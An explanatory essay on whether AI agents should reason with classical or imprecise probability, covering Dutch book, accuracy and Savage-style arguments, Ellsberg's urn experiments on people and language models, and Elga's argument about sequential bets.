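# Should AI agents reason with non-classical probability?

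## What classical probability requires and how a theory can depart from it

Classical probability is the standard mathematical theory of uncertainty. It assigns every event a single number between 0 and 1, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. Statisticians apply it to dice and drug trials. Bayesian philosophers and economists also apply it to degrees of belief, or credences, and hold that a rational agent's credences should obey it. This view is part of most theories of rational agency, including those used in AI research.

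"Non-classical probability" is a loose name for theories that give up some part of this. Some represent a belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Quantum probability, which psychologists borrowed from physics to model human judgement, allows the order of two questions to change the answers. Other theories deal with agents that, like all real reasoners, have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Whether an AI agent should use any of these theories depends on how good the arguments for the classical theory are and whether a real machine would satisfy their premises.

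### The axioms, learning and choice

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave the theory its modern form in 1933. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English edition of that work, starts with a set E of all the ways things could turn out. Events are subsets of E, and they form what he calls a field: if A and B are events, then so are "A and B", "A or B" and "A but not B", and E itself is an event. Probabilities then obey three rules:

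- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
- P(E) = 1.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both happen.

It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Infinite collections of events need one more axiom, which is not used below. Kolmogorov defines the conditional probability of B given A as P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

Bayesians add two rules to Kolmogorov's axioms, one for learning and one for choice. The learning rule is conditioning, under which an agent that learns only A should adopt P(B | A) as its new credence in B. Under the choice rule, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

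Kolmogorov's own example, two tosses of a coin, illustrates all of this. There are four outcomes (HH, HT, TH, TT), and if the coin is fair, each has probability 1/4. The event "repetition" consists of HH and TT, so its probability is 1/2. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that costs $0.40 and pays $1 on a repetition. The expected gain is 1/2 × $0.60 − 1/2 × $0.40 = $0.10, so an agent that cares only about money, and values each dollar equally, should take the bet. Now suppose that before deciding, the agent asks a witness whether at least one toss came up heads, and the witness says yes. That leaves HH, HT and TH. The probability of a repetition falls to (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3, the bet now has an expected loss of about seven cents, and the agent should decline.

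### Why an agent should comply

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing. The argument treats credences as prices, so an agent with credence 0.6 in rain regards $0.60 as fair for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. Suppose the agent also has credence 0.6 in no rain. A bookie sells it both bets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookie would have bought both bets for $0.80 and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss is called a Dutch book. Every violation of the axioms exposes an agent to one, and John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that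 if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

An agent can refuse to bet. The usual reply, which Weisberg reports in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, is that the problem lies in calling a deal fair when it is certain to lose, not in any real danger from bookies. That seems right, but it depends on two further premises. The first is that every credence comes with a single price at which the agent will take either side of a bet. Alan Hájek also starts from this assumption, but says he will relax it later. The second is that bets that are fair individually are also fair together. In the rain case, this is close to assuming that credences add, which is what the argument was meant to prove, and Weisberg thinks it may leave the argument with no force against anyone who doubts additivity.

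David Lewis extended the argument to learning. In the coin example, an agent might plan to keep its credence in a repetition at 1/2 even if the witness reports a head. Before the witness speaks, the bookie buys from the agent, at the agent's price of 1/3, a $1 bet on a repetition that is void if there was no head. If the witness then reports a head, the bookie sells the bet back at the agent's new price of 1/2, and the agent has lost about 17 cents. To make the loss certain, the bookie also starts by selling the agent a bet that pays those 17 cents if there was a head. The agent's credence in a head is 3/4, so this bet costs 12.5 cents. The agent then loses 12.5 cents whichever answer the witness gives. An agent that plans to condition is immune to this.

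Accuracy arguments for the axioms don't involve money. The Brier score adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50 either way, so the agent would have been closer to the truth in every possible world by obeying the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem, which holds for any continuous score that is strictly proper, meaning that the expected score calculated with any probability function is best for that function itself. Under such a score, every credence function that breaks the axioms does worse in all worlds than some function that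 obeys them, and this never happens to a function that obeys them.

The proof depends on the choice of score. Patrick Maher pointed out that unsquared distance is also a natural measure, and by that measure 0.6/0.6 and 0.5/0.5 both score exactly 1.0 in either weather, so the proof fails. The argument also assumes that each belief is a single number, that every possible world is consistent in classical logic, and that the agent's credences do not affect what happens. The last assumption fails if, for example, a mind-reader will make a proposition true or false depending on what the agent believes about it, and the agent may then be more accurate with credences that break the axioms.

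Richard Cox took another route in 1946. He asked what any numerical measure of plausibility would have to look like under two modest assumptions: that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. If these dependences are smooth enough, the measure can be rescaled into a probability function. Joseph Halpern later argued that Cox's theorem has counterexamples and that ruling them out takes assumptions nobody has motivated. Even a repaired version would assume that a plausibility is a single real number. Weisberg also doubts that such assumptions could be more obvious than the additivity they are supposed to justify.

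The most ambitious argument is Leonard Savage's, from 1954. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to derive an agent's utilities from its preferences among gambles with known probabilities. Savage, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. He defined an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, and proposed axioms for preferences among acts. If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, exactly one probability function, combined with a utility function, represents the agent as maximising expected utility.

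Two of the axioms matter most philosophically. The first requires preferences to be transitive and complete, where completeness means that for any two acts the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The other rests on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His illustration, given in *The sure-thing principle* (2012), is a businessman who wonders whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used this only as an informal idea to motivate his formal postulates. The postulate most people have in mind, which *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics* lists as P2, says that if two acts have the same outcomes when some event fails to occur,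 replacing those outcomes with other shared ones must not change the agent's preference between the acts. Maurice Allais built a famous choice problem in which many people find it natural to violate this postulate, even though it sounds harmless.

Completeness is more doubtful, because an agent may be undecided between A and B without regarding them as equally good. If A is improved slightly, an indifferent agent will now choose it, but an undecided agent may stay undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that if "preference" just means choice, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to do something. But that definition ignores the difference between indecision and indifference. Although a machine will always output something, an output it picked at random is poor evidence of a considered ranking.

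Savage's theorem also doesn't show what goes on inside an agent. The probabilities he derives are the ones that fit the agent's choices under the expected-utility formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* observes, they need not be the agent's actual beliefs, since a different formula with different numbers might fit the same choices. A system's choices could therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms while the system computes with something other than these probabilities.

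### Dropping the single number

Classical probability requires an exact answer to questions such as how likely it is that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this example to make the requirement look odd, since it is hard to say why the answer should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the agent has no grounds to choose one probability over another. Ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. A fair coin toss is a case of risk, while the climate in 2080 is at least partly a case of ambiguity.

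The commonest way to represent ambiguity is a credal set, which Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, define as a closed, convex set of probability measures. Convex means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them; closed means that the set includes its own boundary. Each member is an ordinary probability function that obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms, and when the agent learns something, the standard rule is to condition every member separately. A belief that takes this form is an imprecise credence. An event then has a lower probability, the smallest value any member gives it, and an upper probability, the largest. The same goes for anything with a numerical payoff f:

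- lower expectation of f = the smallest expected value of f over the set
- upper expectation of f = the largest expected value of f over the set

Suppose an agent's credal set contains every distribution that puts the probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6. The upper probabilities of rain and no rain are both 0.6, which looks like the pair of credences that lost twenty cents above. But this agent is safe because it violates the Dutch book argument's premise that an agent will buy and sell a bet at the same price. It will pay at most $0.40 for a $1 bet on rain and sell one for no less than $0.60, and between those prices it does nothing. A bookie can sell it bets on both rain and no rain for at most $0.80 in total, and the agent then collects a sure dollar. The corresponding premise in Savage is completeness, but whether that fails depends on how the agent chooses. The maxmin rule, which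 ranks options by their lowest expected value, makes every pair of acts comparable but violates the sure-thing principle. Cox's first assumption also fails, because a lower probability of 0.4 for rain does not determine the lower probability of no rain, which could be anything from 0 to 0.6.

A precise belief that the agent cannot introspect accurately can look like a credal set, but it is not one. Isaac Levi insisted on this distinction. If someone's real credence is 0.53 but they can only report "about a half", they have a problem of introspection, and the classical theory still describes their belief.

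A hierarchical prior, which puts probabilities on probabilities, is the more important case, because it is what many Bayesians have in mind when they say they can already handle ignorance about probabilities. For example, an agent might give a half chance to the hypothesis that a coin has bias 0.4 towards heads and a half chance to bias 0.6. By the theorem on total probability, which Kolmogorov proves, its probability for heads is the average of the two biases, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, or 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5. The agent therefore has one number for heads and one fair price for a bet on it, and it satisfies every axiom, since a weighted average of probability functions is also a probability function. The extra layer does change how the agent learns. After one head, its credence in a second rises to 0.52, whereas an agent certain that the coin is fair stays at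 0.5. But this is still ordinary conditioning. A credal set differs because it has no weights with which to average its members. An AI system that runs a thousand models of the world and weights them by plausibility is using classical probability, however unsure it is which model is right.

### Dropping the common space of events, or logical omniscience

Kolmogorov requires events to form a field, so if A is "yes" to one question and B is "yes" to another, and both belong to the same field, then "A and B" is also an event. Its probability equals both P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B). The chance of two yeses is therefore the same in either order, as long as a single probability distribution covers both questions. Quantum probability does not require a common field. Its events are subspaces of a vector space, and for some pairs of questions no joint event exists, so the probability of "yes,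 then yes" can depend on which question comes first. The probabilities of the possible answers to any single question still add up to 1.

An order effect in a survey does not by itself refute Kolmogorov's theory, though. Kolmogorov attaches probabilities to a definite set of experimental conditions, and asking question A first is a different experiment from asking question B first. A classical modeller can assign separate probabilities to each order without breaking any axiom, but such a model implies nothing about how the two sets of probabilities are related. The case for quantum probability therefore has to depend on whether it predicts that relation correctly.

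Theories for logically limited agents instead give up the rule that P(E) = 1. When probabilities attach to sentences, this rule gives every tautology probability 1, and stronger versions extend it to all logical truths or all necessary truths. For example, the statement that a particular distant, uncomputed digit of pi is even is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so the strongest version permits only a credence of 1 or 0. But an agent that hasn't done the calculation has no basis for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books says that a credence of 0.5 can be more reasonable here, even though it leaves the agent open to a sure loss. It also cites Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara's point that a bookie may have to know a very complicated logical truth to exploit such an agent. More careful reasoning won't solve the problem in general, because no procedure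 can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth.

In a milder, everyday case, Lois Lane can reasonably think Superman is more likely than Clark Kent to save the world today, until she finds out that they are the same man. Weisberg uses this example to explain why many philosophers prefer to attach probabilities to sentences. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested how to make personal probability more realistic in this respect, and Richard Pettigrew has since drawn on the idea to ask what accuracy arguments support when the agent knows that classical logic is correct but does not know all the logical facts. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in, is an attempt to describe good reasoning in that position. All of these approaches leave the logic unchanged. If the logic is changed too, the Dutch book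 and accuracy arguments support modified axioms that match the new logic.

### Describing people, setting norms, building systems

A formalism for uncertainty can describe how people actually judge and choose, set a norm for an ideal agent, or serve as a representation that designers build into a system because it makes the system behave well. Evidence that a formalism does one of these jobs well is often weak evidence about the others.

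If experiments show that people's answers depend on the order of the questions, that bears directly on how people reason. It has little bearing on how they ought to reason, since people also make arithmetical mistakes and no one proposes a new arithmetic. The philosopher Mark Kaplan's argument for imprecise credences is normative. He thinks the classical theory sets the wrong standard, and that even an agent with perfect powers of calculation would be wrong to settle on one number when its evidence is thin. He does not object that the theory is too hard for people to follow, because a standard can be worth aiming at even if nobody reaches it. His classical opponents reply that only our limited powers stand in the way of precision, and surveys of how people reason will not settle that dispute.

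Engineering uses of probability have their own tests. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) took a view of expected utility that suits an engineer. Analysing a decision this way compares it to a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be a good one in a given case. The regulation paper by Singh and colleagues describes an engineering use that has little to do with anyone's beliefs. Their regulator can see only how an AI provider's models perform on test data, and wants a licensing scheme under which providers that break the rules expect to lose money and so stay away, while those that keep the rules expect to profit. They prove that such a scheme exists exactly when the set of rule-breaking test distributions is a credal set. The set has to be convex because otherwise a provider with two failing models could switch between them at random and produce results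 that pass. The theorem would hold even if everyone involved were a strict Bayesian.

An AI agent's own beliefs and its model of what people believe need not share a formalism. An agent might use a quantum model to predict how the next person in a poll will answer. The model gives an ordinary probability for each answer, which the agent can use in ordinary expected-utility calculations. Similarly, an agent with imprecise credences about the climate could model its user as a textbook Bayesian. But an agent can misinterpret people when its model of them is too narrow. Suppose an assistant can represent a user's belief only as a single number, and the user declines both sides of a bet at every price between 5 and 50 cents. The assistant will have to attribute this to error or an unusual attitude to gambling, when the user may simply have no opinion more precise than that range.

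## Ellsberg's urn: betting when the odds are unknown

The best-known case against using a single probability is a set of two choices between bets that Daniel Ellsberg devised. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor doesn't know. The bettor first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. The bettor then chooses between winning $100 if it is black or yellow and winning $100 if it is red or yellow.

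| Bet | Chance of winning $100 | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, each time taking the bet whose odds they know. Suppose such a person maximises expected utility with probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Preferring red to black means r > b. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means b + y > r + y, and so b > r, which contradicts the first preference. Risk aversion can't explain the choices, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing. A hierarchical prior over the possible mixtures can't explain them either, because averaging over the mixtures gives a single probability for black.

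These preferences violate Savage's postulate P2. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and black both pay nothing. Changing that shared payoff to $100 turns them into the other pair of bets, so P2 requires the preference to stay the same. Savage had defended his postulates by asking readers whether, on reflection, they wanted to obey them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) replied that many reasonable people do not, and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly". Savage himself was one of them when Ellsberg put the questions to him. Ellsberg did not run a controlled experiment. He suggested that such people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they don't expect the worst.

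### The maxmin rule and its rivals

The natural credal set for this urn contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the rest. An agent using the maxmin rule then chooses the popular bets, as the last column of the table shows. The bet on black does worst if the urn has no black balls, and the bet on red-or-yellow does worst if it has 60 black balls. The agent therefore judges the two bets by different members of its credal set, which an agent with one probability function cannot do.

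With the full range, the rule is so cautious that the agent would rather have one cent than a bet that pays $100 on black. But the rule can produce the popular pair of choices without being this cautious. If the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the lowest expected values are $16.67 for black and $50 for red-or-yellow, and the agent still prefers the known odds both times. Any range that extends both below and above 1/3 leads to the same preferences.

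Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences amount to following this rule. Their agent chooses among acts whose results may themselves be lotteries with known odds. Four of their axioms are standard:

- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- They do not jump when the odds change slightly.
- An act that does at least as well in every state is at least as good.
- The agent is not indifferent between everything.

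The classical theory adds an independence axiom, under which mixing the same third act into two options, in the same proportion, never changes the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this only for third acts that give the same result in every state. Their last axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, if an agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, an even mixture of the two bets wins with a chance of exactly 1/3, whatever is in the urn, so it hedges against the unknown odds. An agent that satisfies all six axioms ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probabilities.

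An agent's choices alone do not show how much of its caution comes from belief, so that set may not represent its beliefs. A popular generalisation of maxmin, called α-maxmin, gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and 1 − α to the highest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that translates directly to the urn. An agent with α = 3/4 and the full range of probabilities for black, from 0 to 2/3, values a bet on black at $16.7 and a bet on red-or-yellow at $50. A pure maxmin agent with the range 1/6 to 1/2 assigns the same values, so an observer could not distinguish the two agents by their bets alone.

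Other rules for credal sets do not rank all the options. E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, permits an option if it is best under at least one member of the set. Maximality permits an option unless some single alternative beats it under every member. Both rules permit either choice in each pair of Ellsberg's bets. They allow the popular pattern and its opposite, so they don't explain why people tend to prefer the known odds.

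The rules disagree when a third option is added. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays $100 on black, a bet that pays $100 on yellow, and a sure $30. Maxmin selects the $30, because each bet has a worst-case expected value of zero. E-admissibility rules out the $30, because under every mixture at least one of the bets has an expected value of $33.33 or more. Maximality allows the $30, because neither bet beats it under every mixture.

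The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, averages over the possible mixtures instead of judging a bet by its worst case. The agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the mixtures and calculates the bet's expected utility under each one. It then applies a concave function to those expected utilities before averaging them, so bad mixtures lower the bet's value more than good ones raise it. Suppose the agent considers only the two extreme urns, with no black balls and with 60, thinks them equally likely, and uses the square root as its concave function. The bet on black is then worth (½√0 + ½√66.7)² = $16.7, against $33.3 for red. Red-or-yellow is worth (½√100 + ½√33.3)² = $62.2, against $66.7 for black-or-yellow. The agent has a complete hierarchical prior but still makes Ellsberg's choices, because it doesn't multiply the two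 layers of probability into one.

These rules differ in how easily they can be fitted to data. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) describes a statistical method for scoring how closely an agent's choices follow a stated standard. Maxmin is awkward to use with this method, because a minimum has kinks and the software relies on gradients. The smooth model would be easier. Levi's theory can't be used, because it doesn't reduce each option to a single number.

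### What people do

Researchers have found Ellsberg's pattern in many experiments, but its strength depends a good deal on how they measure it. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white. They looked for the chance of red at which each person became indifferent between the known and unknown bets, rather than recording a single choice. The assumption that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted the answers better than the rival theories did, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect.

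Dembo and colleagues analysed a much richer set of choices, from an experiment by David Ahn and others in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid off in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to 2/3, as in Ellsberg's urn. A person could avoid all ambiguity by holding equal amounts of the two assets with unknown probabilities.

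For each person and theory, Dembo and colleagues calculated a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the choices fit the theory perfectly and 0.9 means that they would fit after shrinking the budgets by a tenth. Expected utility with equal probabilities scored above 0.9 for 28.6% of people, and a very broad class of theories that allow multiple probabilities scored above 0.9 for 68.2%. Part of that gap was inevitable, because the broad class includes expected utility as a special case. A fairer comparison is between α-maxmin and theories that keep a single probability but drop the expected-utility formula. α-maxmin fit better for 42.9% of people and the single-probability theories for 44.8%. The best-fitting α was usually just above 1/2, where 1/2 is neutral and 1 is pure maxmin.

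They also compared these people with 168 others who faced the same task with all three probabilities known. Expected utility described both groups about equally well. Much of the theory's apparent failure under ambiguity is therefore probably ordinary inconsistency, which people also show when the odds are known.

A 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy suggested that ambiguity aversion is related to how people handle compound probabilities. Halevy asked people to price bets on four urns. One urn's contents were known and another's were unknown. A lottery with known odds would decide the contents of the other two, so multiplying the probabilities gave the same chance of winning as for the known urn. The people who priced these compound bets like the known urn were nearly all neutral towards ambiguity, while ambiguity-averse people usually priced the compound bets lower too. The smooth model predicts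 this pattern, but the pattern also fits the view that people dislike any gamble they find hard to work out. Dembo and colleagues note that Halevy concluded no single model fit everyone.

The correlation may not be causal, either. The paper *Words or Numbers?* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which an intervention designed to reduce people's aversion to compound risks had no effect on their aversion to ambiguity. If trouble with multiplication were the whole explanation, the intervention should have reduced both aversions.

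People sometimes seek ambiguity. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann found in 2018 that ambiguity aversion was typical for gains with moderate odds. When they lowered the odds or introduced losses, most people were neutral or preferred the ambiguous option. Pure maxmin cannot account for this. Suppose one urn holds ten colours in equal numbers and another holds the same colours in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $100 if a chosen colour is drawn is worth $10 with the known urn, but its worst-case value with the unknown urn is zero, so a maxmin agent always picks the known urn.

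With α = 0.6, α-maxmin does better. It values the unknown urn at 0.4 × $100 = $40, well above $10, but with only two colours, the same $40 is less than the known urn's $50. One weight can thus produce both ambiguity aversion at even odds and ambiguity seeking for long shots. For losses, however, it fits people's behaviour less well. At even odds, the agent values a possible $100 loss at −$60 with the unknown urn and −$50 with the known one, so it avoids ambiguity where people are often neutral towards it or seek it.

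### Reason, error or suspicion

None of this shows whether Ellsberg's choices are sensible. The bettor may suspect a trick. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life to the urn, because someone who offers a bet in ordinary life often knows more than the person taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suspicion can produce Ellsberg's choices in a model with precise probabilities.

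Suppose the bettor thinks there is an even chance that whoever offers a bet has filled the urn to make that bet as unlikely to win as possible, and otherwise expects equal numbers of black and yellow. The bet on black then wins with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, and the bet on red-or-yellow with probability ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½. Both are worse than the known alternatives. The earlier contradiction disappears because the offer of a particular bet is evidence about the urn.

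An experimenter can remove the grounds for suspicion by letting bettors name the winning colour after someone has filled the urn. Aversion to unknown odds persists in experiments that give people this choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can reply that habits outlast the conditions that made them useful. That seems plausible, but it implies that the choices people make in the laboratory are mistakes, even if the habit serves them well elsewhere.

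The freedom to choose a colour also supports a more direct argument, which Howard Raiffa made in reply to Ellsberg in 1961. A bettor can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If the true chance of black is b, the chance of winning is ½b + ½(⅔ − b) = ⅓, whatever b is. This is the same as the chance of winning a bet on red, so paying extra to bet on red is hard to justify.

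The extra can be large. Suppose the prize for a bet on black or a bet on yellow rises to $190, while the prize for red stays at $100. When choosing between single bets, the maxmin agent whose range for black is 1/6 to 1/2 still takes red, worth $33.3, because the lowest expected value of a bet on either other colour is $31.7. Tossing the coin to choose between black and yellow would give the agent a one-in-three chance of $190, worth $63.3, whatever the mix of colours in the urn. A maxmin agent that compares whole plans will therefore use the coin, but one that reconsiders after the toss will be holding a bet on a single colour and will want to switch back to red. Imprecise credences cause this kind of trouble when an agent makes several decisions in sequence.

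Hedging also complicates the experiments. Researchers often pay subjects for one decision picked at random. Someone who takes both ambiguous bets, black and red-or-yellow, then wins with probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, the same as someone who takes both known ones. Dembo and colleagues cite a study by Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li in which paying this way roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion, and about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects seemed to treat their decisions as one combined gamble. Older experiments that used this method may therefore have understated how much people dislike an isolated ambiguous bet. Many people also seem to stop avoiding ambiguity once they have a hedge.

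Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected more broadly that agents following theories of ambiguity aversion may abandon their own plans, let past gains and losses sway them, or refuse free information. They thought this discredited the theories. Marciano Siniscalchi replied the same year that such behaviour reflects trade-offs that arise naturally once ambiguity matters to an agent. Siniscalchi seems right that an agent can knowingly accept these drawbacks without being confused. But someone designing an agent would still have to show that it gets something in return.

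Caution is most defensible in a single bet that the bettor cannot hedge, against someone who may have chosen both the urn and the colour. Even then, a suspicious classical agent might act the same way. Anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices as a response to ambiguity itself has to hold that knowing nothing about the relative chances of black and yellow differs from thinking them equally likely, and that this difference should affect how one acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Katie Steele with pointing out that a precise credence hidden from introspection could not justify the choices, because no such credence recommends both.

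### Language models

The pattern also appears in language models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave four models Ellsberg's two-urn version of the problem. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 in an unknown proportion. The model chose an urn for a $20 bet on red, and then for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and picked the 50-50 urn for both bets every time.

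Bini and colleagues classed these answers as human-like and irrational, but the design doesn't establish that. A classical agent that thinks the two colours equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns. The models had to choose one urn, so a model that broke ties in favour of the known urn would give exactly these answers without violating any axiom. The known urn also came first in both questions, so a habit of picking the first option would produce the same answers. And the problem is so famous that the models may have learned the usual human answer from their training data.

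*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, including some that write out their reasoning before they answer. When Qwen3-4B was given the probabilities, it nearly maximised expected value, switching from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more. Yet it strongly preferred a known 50/50 chance to an unknown mixture with the same prize, and most of the other models chose the known chance almost every time, so a general dislike of risk is an unlikely explanation. But the models again had to choose between options of equal expected value, and they bet only on red, so a model that assigned red a probability below one half in the unknown urn could have given the same answers.

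Tak and colleagues could also change the preference for known odds. When they added a pattern associated with sadness to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, the model chose the known odds less often, as sad people do in some experiments. Asking the model to act sad made it choose them modestly more often. If its choices did reflect a view about unknown probabilities, that view was not very stable.

Helzner also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Ellsberg-style urns, but that study could not detect ambiguity aversion because its statistical model assumes expected utility. All the models in these experiments are much less capable than the strongest ones in use at the end of 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

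A better test would be easy to run. It would offer $100 on the known urn against $105 on the unknown one, ask about red and black separately, and vary the order of the options. Any classical agent that prefers more money to less will choose the unknown urn for at least one colour, because red and black cannot both have a chance below one half in that urn. If a model reliably chose the known urn for both colours, no single probability could explain its choices.

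## Elga's two bets: what imprecise credences cost over time

Most of the trouble with imprecise credences appears when an agent has to make more than one decision. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will also be toothpaste. Many philosophers would recommend an imprecise credence, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.8, but Elga argues that no perfectly rational agent would have one.

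Let H be a claim in which an agent has this credence. Someone offers the agent bet A and then, straight afterwards, bet B:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

The agent knows from the start that both offers are coming. It cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and learns nothing about H between the offers. Elga's main premise is that a rational agent in this position will take at least one of the bets, because taking both is $5 better than taking neither, whether or not H is true.

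An agent with a precise credence always accepts at least one of the bets, because bet A has a positive expected value if the credence is below 0.6 and bet B has one if it is above 0.4. But a maxmin agent that judges each bet separately declines both. The worst case for A is a probability of 0.8, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × (−$10) + 0.2 × $15 = −$5. The worst case for B is 0.1, which gives 0.1 × $15 + 0.9 × (−$10) = −$7.50. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, also allows the agent to decline both, since each refusal is best under some member of the credal set.

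Elga considers several ways to prevent this and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint, 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, but if the evidence can justify such an exact price, there was no reason to object to an exact credence. The agent could also narrow its beliefs to fit its actions. After declining A, it would keep only the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and would then take B. But it would be changing its mind about H without any new evidence. For example, someone who put on a rain poncho when a suede jacket would have been just as reasonable would have to become more confident of rain.

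### Looking ahead and keeping to a plan

The argument had a gap, which Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed out and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledged. A maxmin agent that knows B is coming can work out what it will do about B before it decides on A. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, gives the lowest expected values:

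| | Accept B | Decline B |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | $5 | −$5 |
| After declining A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will accept B if it already holds A, and otherwise decline it. So its choice about A is between a sure $5 and nothing, and it takes both bets. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that this works for any range of credences, provided the agent knows its own credences, remembers what it chose and expects to keep following the maxmin rule. An agent that follows E-admissibility or maximality can still end up with neither bet, because those rules permit either choice about B and the agent can't predict which it will make.

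Mahtani doubts that agents with imprecise credences can predict their own bets. Someone with a vague opinion about H might pay 45 cents at ten o'clock for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, then refuse the same offer five minutes later with no new evidence. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of imprecise credences, and that a theory that treats every future bet as predictable misdescribes them. This seems more convincing for people than for machines, since a program that stores a credal set and calculates minimum values can predict its next choice exactly. But a language model is more like Mahtani's bettor if its answers vary from one run to the next.

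Another solution is a rule that takes account of earlier choices. The agent may choose any sequence of actions that is best under at least one member of its credal set. No single probability supports declining both bets, so an agent that has declined A has to take B. Making a plan at the start and carrying it out, which its defenders call resolute choice, has the same effect. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible. His example is Sally, who cares only about money. If she has declined A, her possible gains and losses from B are exactly what they would be if nobody had ever offered her A, so it is hard to see why she must take B in the first case but may decline it in the second.

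Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who keep their plans sometimes get more of what they want. This is a good argument for someone designing an agent, who can judge the whole sequence of choices in advance and has reason to prefer an agent that ends up with more money. It may not persuade Sally when she is deciding about B.

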